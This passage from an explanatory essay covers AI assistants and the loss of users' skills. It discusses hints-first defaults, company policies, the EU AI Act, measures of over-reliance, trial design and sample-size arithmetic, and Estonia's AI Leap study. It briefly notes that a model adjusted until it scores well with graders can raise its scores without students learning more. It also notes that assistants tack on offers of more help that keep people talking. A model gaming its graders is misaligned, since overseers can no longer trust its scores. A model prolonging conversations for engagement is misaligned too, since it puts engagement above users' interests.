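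They add that academic researchers tend to follow the industry's priorities and choose problems where they can make quick progress. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some papers, and researchers in education and human-computer interaction usually publish elsewhere, so the count shows neglect in one technical community rather than in research as a whole. They say their explanation for the neglect is based largely on their own perception.

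OpenAI's writing gives some support to the commercial argument. The company allows developers to restrict what users can do with its models, trusting that developers who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition is a sensible check on a badly designed shopping assistant, but it also penalizes a homework assistant that gives hints if students can switch to one that gives answers.

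Companies also adjust their defaults to what users seem to like. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened how long some of its models think before replying because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But commercial pressure doesn't always work against protection. Chalkidis and Søgaard had complained that assistants end long answers with offers to do more, which they saw as a way to keep people talking. In March 2026, OpenAI released an update that reduced phrases such as "If you want…", apparently because users also found them annoying, or at least because OpenAI thought conversations read better without them.

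The incentives are different when the buyer is not the user. A school that buys an AI tutor wants its students to pass exams without it, so a supplier could win the contract by showing that its hints help students do that.

### Who should choose the default

A company that runs an assistant can reach everyone who uses it, but it knows little about why each person is asking. OpenAI generally handles this by letting people override its choices. It puts as many rules as possible at its lowest level of authority, where the context of a conversation can override them without an explicit instruction, partly to avoid being paternalistic. A request-only default would fit this approach well because it gives way to any clear request, but a hints-first default for all adults would not fit.

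The Model Spec most directly covers emotional reliance. Assistants should not encourage people to withdraw from friends and family, and they should help users "build tools" for handling life rather than make decisions for them. In one example, a user asks whether to end a relationship, and the assistant should help them think about it instead of answering yes or no. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, adding guidance on how assistants should relate to teenagers and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's summary of the changes doesn't mention users losing skills.

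Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance on the assistant for work if the person would endorse it on reflection, and says that someone who asks for code may or may not want to learn programming. Asking what the person would endorse is close to the distinction between the carpenter and the student, and it is a better test than how much someone uses the assistant. It is also harder to apply, because the assistant usually has to guess the answer from a few lines of text.

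Companies have begun to use age as one basis for default settings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version that applies automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, the assistant can redirect them to study mode. Study mode is on by default only during "Study Hours", which a teenager or parent chooses.

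The redirection protects students who would never look for a study mode, but it depends on the system recognizing homework. OpenAI has not said how often it succeeds or how many teenagers follow the suggestion. Age is also only a rough guide to a user's purpose. A 17-year-old building an app may only want working code, while a 30-year-old nursing student may need the practice.

Study Hours are a good compromise between a restriction and an optional mode. Like turning down a water heater, choosing them takes one decision, which a parent or student can make at a calm moment instead of relying on willpower every evening. However, the most careful families will probably be the first to adopt them.

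Teachers know better than an AI company what an assignment is for. A maths teacher can require hints for fractions this month and allow full answers next year, when fractions are only a step in a physics problem. Employers know what skills a job requires, but their motives are mixed. A hospital may need nurses who can calculate a dose when the computers are down, yet prefer whichever setting helps staff treat today's patients fastest. Adults using an assistant for themselves should generally make the final decision about its settings, partly out of respect for their autonomy and partly because they can easily stop using it.

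The law could require minimum protections where none of these people has enough reason to provide them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must also supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. High-risk uses include grading exams and screening job applicants, but not answering ordinary homework questions.

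The Act regulates design, but for automation bias it only requires a design that helps people stay aware of the bias. In injury-prevention terms this is active protection, because it depends on a tired examiner remembering the bias at the 200th essay. A company could comply by adding a warning, though it could also go further and ask examiners for their own grade before showing them the system's.

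These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as exam grading. It also proposed easing the duty on organizations to teach their staff about AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only one law that directly addresses deskilling or addiction, a recent Chinese law whose measures include time quotas and reminders. Those measures target harm to mental health, and their exact scope is unclear.

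A law about defaults would be easier to enforce than a law about awareness because defaults are easier to check. Nobody can see whether an examiner is staying alert to automation bias, but an inspector can send a school's AI tutor a hundred fraction problems with the word "help" and count how often it gives away the answer.

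## Measuring whether a default protects reasoning

An inspector can check that a school's AI tutor withholds answers, but that check doesn't show whether its students reason better as a result. To find out, researchers have to measure how people behave with the assistant and what they can do without it.

### Six outcomes and how to calculate them

| Outcome | Formula | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong answers the person accepted ÷ wrong answers the assistant gave | Present |
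| Under-reliance rate | Right answers the person rejected ÷ right answers the assistant gave | Present |
| Answer-offloading rate | Problems on which the person asked for the complete answer ÷ problems practised | Present |
| Unaided performance | Problems solved ÷ problems set | Absent |
| Skip rate (a measure of persistence) | Problems skipped ÷ problems set | Absent |
| Confidence gap | Actual score − the score the person predicted | Absent |

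Someone can accept a wrong answer without relying on the assistant for it. If a student works out 5/6 − 1/3 as 4/3 and a faulty assistant also gives 4/3, the mistake was the student's own. Researchers therefore often ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that use this first answer. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. The weight of advice does something similar for numbers:

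weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

A nurse who first estimates a dose of 40 mg, gets 60 mg from the assistant and settles on 55 mg has given the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75.

However, asking for a first answer is itself a kind of cognitive forcing. A trial that did this all term would give the control group some of the protection being tested. It is better to measure over-reliance in one short session at the end.

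The offloading formula has a similar problem. Maier and colleagues counted requests for complete answers, which worked because their assistant seldom gave one unasked. An ordinary assistant may give the full solution to a student who wrote only "help", and the formula would then show no offloading. A trial comparing assistants should instead count the problems on which students saw the complete answer before making a real attempt.

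Researchers usually express gaps in unaided performance in standard deviations so that they can compare tests of different lengths. In the British fractions experiment, which used a six-question test, one standard deviation was about 33 percentage points. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 6.5 points, or 0.4 of a question.

Skipping is a reasonable measure of persistence if wrong answers carry no penalty, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, because people then have no reason to skip for fear of being wrong. But someone who can't subtract fractions has more reason to skip. Recording how long people try before giving up, and comparing people with similar pretest scores, would help separate persistence from ability.

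The confidence gap shows whether people overestimate themselves in general, but not whether they know which of their answers are wrong, which a nurse needs to know to decide when to check a dose. Maier and colleagues measured this with a score called the AUC. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, it is the share in which the person was more confident of the right one. Someone guessing which of their answers were right would score 0.5 on average.

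Suppose a student gets four questions right, with confidence of 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, and two wrong, with confidence of 60% and 30%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The student was more confident in the right answer in seven of them, so the AUC is about 0.88. The AUC is undefined for someone who gets everything right or everything wrong, which happens often on a six-question test.

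### Why satisfaction, time and assisted scores can mislead

Since January 2026, Estonia's national AI Leap program (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) has offered upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. In a student survey reported by TI-Hüpe (2026), overall satisfaction with the app was 3.07, against a target of 4.2. One of the main complaints was that the app, which was designed to ask questions, asked too many. Other students liked the questions, including one who compared the app to an assistant teacher.

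A low rating therefore doesn't show that the app fails to teach. It does suggest that many students will stop using it, which matters just as much for a default. Some complaints were about ordinary faults. For example, the app answered only in Estonian by default, which confused students learning a foreign language. Only 182 students answered the survey, so their views may not be typical.

Counting use is no better a measure, because a dashboard that counted messages would have recorded the Tennessee students' unrelated remarks and requests for answers as engagement. Measuring time is also ambiguous, because a student may take an extra ten minutes to work through a hint or to argue with the tutor.

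Scores with the assistant present can easily be mistaken for learning. In the British experiment, people with only the assistant solved 77% of the practice problems and people without AI solved 68%, but that lead disappeared on the unaided test. A stricter target during practice may not help either. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that a mastery requirement got more students to answer three questions in a row correctly, but did not by itself improve their results on a delayed test.

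### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have given people the same protective setting either as a default or as an option and then tested them alone. Here is how one could work, using nursing students who are learning to calculate drug doses:

1. Every student takes a supervised test without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assign the students to four groups, all with the same underlying model.
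3. The students use their assistant for a term. The researchers record who changes the setting, what help students ask for and how often they try a problem first.
4. At the end of the term, the students take a second supervised test without AI. They also check some doses with an assistant that makes a few planted errors, which the researchers explain afterwards.
5. Six weeks later, when the course has moved on to another topic, they take a third unaided test with new questions.
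6. The researchers compare the groups according to a plan they published before collecting any data.

| Group | How the assistant starts | What students can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Full answers | Nothing |
| Advice only | Full answers, with a message recommending that students try first | Nothing |
| Opt-in | Full answers | They can turn on hints before answers |
| Default | Hints before answers | They can turn the hints off |

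The switch should be equally easy to find and use in both groups that have one. If turning hints off took five clicks and turning them on took one, the trial would partly measure the effect of the extra clicks. All four groups should also get the same notice of the tests, because people who expect a test may ask for fewer answers.

The delayed test helps distinguish a passing drop in effort from a lack of skill. If a gap between the groups is gone six weeks later, it was probably caused by a drop in effort. If the gap remains, that is better evidence that some students failed to learn.

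The researchers also need to know which students use other assistants. They could survey students anonymously or, with their consent, install a browser extension that records which assistants they open but not what they type. They should not exclude students who leave the hint-first assistant for ChatGPT, because a default can drive students away.

Publishing a trial's plan in advance makes it harder to choose the most flattering result later. In the Khanmigo trial's public registration, *AI-Powered Tutoring*, Oreopoulos (2026) explains that all students in the program would get Khanmigo to "maximize power for estimating the full program". That was reasonable for a trial of limited size, but it ruled out a randomized comparison of Khan Academy with and without the AI. The registration also describes a one-year program with more results a year after it ended, but the researchers tested the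 program for two years instead. The change may have been sensible, but it seems to have left the study without a delayed test, and outsiders can see this because the plan is public.

### Comparing people as assigned

The main result of such a trial should be the intention-to-treat effect. This is the average score of everyone assigned to the default minus the average score of everyone assigned to the option, including those who changed the setting on the first day.

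Studying only the people who kept the hints can show an effect where there is none. Suppose hints are useless, and 80% of the default group keep them and average 70%, while the other 20% are weaker students who turn them off and average 50%. Those who kept the hints scored 20 points higher than those who didn't, but the whole group averages 66%, the same as it would have without the default.

Comparing people as assigned also fits the decision schools and companies face, because they can set the default for everyone but can't control who keeps it. For example, a school deciding whether to adopt Khan Academy's program needs the effect of assigning students to it, rather than the larger full-participation estimate that Khan emphasizes. Some of the school's own students will also take part for only some of the year.

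Suppose 80% of students keep the hints when they are the default, 10% turn them on when they are an option, and hints raise the unaided scores of those who use them by 0.2 standard deviations. As in the rule of efficacy times coverage, the expected difference is

0.2 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14 standard deviations.

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With the usual 5% threshold and a two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is

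n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.14, this gives 800 people per group, or 3,200 for all four. The British experiment had about 140 per group.

The number grows quickly when people avoid the hints. The table fixes the share of people who practise with hints at 10% in the opt-in group and varies only the share in the default group.

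| Default group who practise with hints | Expected difference (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.14 | 800 |
| 60% | 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.06 | about 4,400 |
| 20% | 0.02 | about 39,000 |

Going to another assistant has the same effect on the trial as turning the hints off. If 80% of students keep the setting but a quarter of those students do their homework in another chatbot, only 60% practise with hints, and the trial needs twice as many people. The company's records would still show that 80% had kept the default.

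By the same arithmetic, an optional study mode is hard to evaluate. If only 10% of people use it, offering it has an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect that. A trial with 800 per group could show that the default works better than the option, but would be too small to show that the option has any effect.

An effect of 0.2 among users may also be optimistic, since it is more than twice the gain that Oreopoulos and Low found from assigning students to Khan Academy with Khanmigo for a school year. If hints raised users' scores by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the trial would need four times as many people, or 3,200 per group.

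A good pretest reduces the number of students a trial needs because it accounts for much of the variation between them. If pretest and final scores correlate at 0.7, the trial needs only about half as many students. Researchers may have to assign whole classes if classmates would otherwise share answers, but this increases the number needed. Students in one class tend to resemble each other, so each extra student adds less information. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the trial would need 3.4 times as many students.

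### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group called SCALE. It has five parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches by default |
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in real conversations and label features such as error correction |
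| Quality graders | Score each moment on whether the learner reached their goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice |
| Longitudinal graders | Follow changes in the same person's engagement, persistence and study strategies |
| Standardized tests | Measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access |

Schools can add their own exam scores, classroom observations and attendance records. OpenAI wants each education system to decide which outcomes matter most, since an assistant might improve short-term recall while reducing persistence or independent motivation.

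Following the same learners for months is an improvement on a single exam. But the classifiers and graders can evaluate only conversations, so they miss work that a student does on paper or copies from another chatbot. They also can't distinguish students who stopped asking for help because they had learned the method from those who had given up.

In a randomized trial, a comparison group without the assistant has no conversations to grade, so only the tests and exam scores can show whether access helped. Persistence in a conversation also differs from the persistence Liu and colleagues measured, which was whether people kept trying after losing the assistant.

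### The Estonian study

The Estonian app runs on ChatGPT but behaves differently. In an example from Apolitical's case study *AI Leap*, a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, and the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Its developers check it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it gets students to explain their reasoning and catch their own mistakes.

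The University of Tartu is working with Stanford and OpenAI on a randomized trial of the app that uses chat logs and standardized tests. OpenAI says the study covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. TI-Hüpe says more than 9,000 are in the research, so the larger figure seems to be everyone who was offered the app.

By early December 2026, no results on learning appear to have come out. Apolitical expected findings later in 2026, but TI-Hüpe plans to publish interim results during the 2026–27 school year and results on the program's impact in 2027–28.

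Students have used the app less than OpenAI's description of the study might suggest. By May 2026, 19,674 students had been invited, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 were using the app in a given month, or 29% of those invited. If the app raised the unaided scores of these monthly users by 0.2 standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 4,700 students per group, slightly more than the 4,500 per group that a study of 9,000 would provide. A pretest would reduce the number needed, but assigning whole schools instead of individual students would increase it.

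Many students have an easier option. Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. Before the launch, Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap Foundation, expected this to be a problem. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* quotes him describing "a device in your pocket that answers everything". The trial could therefore provide some of the best evidence so far of how well a restrictive assistant works when students can easily leave it. It is less useful for comparing a default with an option, because students have to choose to open the app before its default can affect them.

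Estonia is expanding the program before it knows the results. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the program is reaching vocational and basic schools this school year, though basic-school students can't use the app yet and the focus there is on training teachers. Visak says these younger students already use AI on a massive scale, which is a good reason not to wait. But the foundation plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible, so the first results may apply to a version that students no longer use. If an expansion reaches schools in random order, the schools still waiting can serve as a comparison group.

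### When a provider measures its own product

Unlike outside researchers, AI companies can randomly assign a default to millions of people and see who turns it off. They sometimes publish unwelcome results. OpenAI reported that study mode made no clear difference in neuroscience, and a study by two researchers, one of whom works at Anthropic, found that programmers learned less with an assistant.

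A company that runs its own study chooses the comparison. OpenAI left ordinary ChatGPT out of its study-mode trial, so the trial could not have shown that students learn less from the company's main product than from study mode.

OpenAI also wants to use the measurement suite to improve its models. That is sensible, but if the company adjusts a model until it scores well with the graders, the model's scores can rise without students learning more. The final judgement should come from tests that the company did not use to adjust the model.

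The Estonian partners are not fully independent either. Researchers at the University of Tartu helped build the app, and the university is now running the trial. Its Centre for Ethics also assessed the program's risks. AI Leap calls this assessment independent, though the AI Leap Foundation commissioned it. The Centre still criticized the program, listing 12 risks that include damage to honest learning and to the relationship between teachers and students. It recommended judging the app partly by whether it helps students learn deeply, and regularly reassessing the program's impact.

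In a better arrangement, the company would assign the settings and supply the usage records, and an outside group with its own funding would choose the tests, keep the scores and have the right to publish whatever it found.

### Problems that randomization does not solve

People get better at a test by taking it, but the comparison is still fair if every group improves equally. However, recalling a method during a test is also practice, so frequent testing could protect the skills of students who otherwise copy every answer. The default would then look less useful than it is. Researchers can limit this by using new questions each time and by giving some randomly chosen students only the final test.

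Dropouts can distort the results more. Suppose 80 of the 100 students in a group would score 70% and the other 20 would score 40%, for an average of 64%. If ten of the weaker students find the hints so annoying that they skip the final test, the remaining students average about 67%. The default appears to have raised scores by almost three points, or about 0.08 standard deviations, although nobody learned anything. The best remedy is to test all the students during class, including those who stopped using the assistant months earlier.

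Some skills have no agreed test. Researchers keep using fraction problems partly because anyone can mark them, but people also ask assistants for help with essays, business plans and personal decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of an AI's text survives in the final draft. This shows how much someone used the assistant, but not whether they could have written the piece alone. To test that, judges who don't know which group each student was in could grade essays the students wrote under supervision.

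For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes days or weeks later. They define over-reliance as relying on the assistant and not getting the result one wanted. But someone who follows good advice about a job interview can still lose to a stronger candidate, and that person has not over-relied. Such outcomes are more useful when averaged over many people than when used to judge one person.

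An average effect can also hide differences in who benefits. A default that raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations in the stronger half of students and lowered them by 0.02 in the weaker half would have the same average effect, 0.14, as one that helped everyone equally. A trial with 800 people per group could probably detect that difference of 0.32 between the halves, but it would need about 3,200 per group to detect a difference of 0.14 between them. Researchers should divide students by their pretest scores rather than by how they later used the assistant, since the default may have changed how they used it.

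### Records that outsiders can use

Injury researchers could evaluate seat belts without a carmaker's cooperation, because officials recorded deaths and anyone could see from the roadside who was wearing a belt. No public record shows who failed to learn fractions because of an assistant. The closest equivalent is the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 of its incidents and classified an incident as over-reliance only if three language models all agreed. The number of over-reliance incidents has risen as AI has spread, and their share of all incidents has not fallen over the past decade. But an incident enters the database only if somebody notices and reports it, so the database may include a lawyer who cites invented cases but will miss an auditor who slowly forgets how to plan an audit. It also doesn't show how many people used an assistant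 without trouble, so researchers can't use it to calculate a rate of harm.

Schools, licensing boards and hospitals already keep some of the records that researchers need, such as scores on supervised exams and how often doctors find growths without AI. Outsiders lack information about the assistants. If companies published when and where they changed a default, and what share of users in each age group kept it, researchers could compare exam results before and after the change, the same method they used to study seat-belt laws. They could learn more if a company introduced the change in randomly chosen regions first. None of this would require a company to release anyone's conversations.
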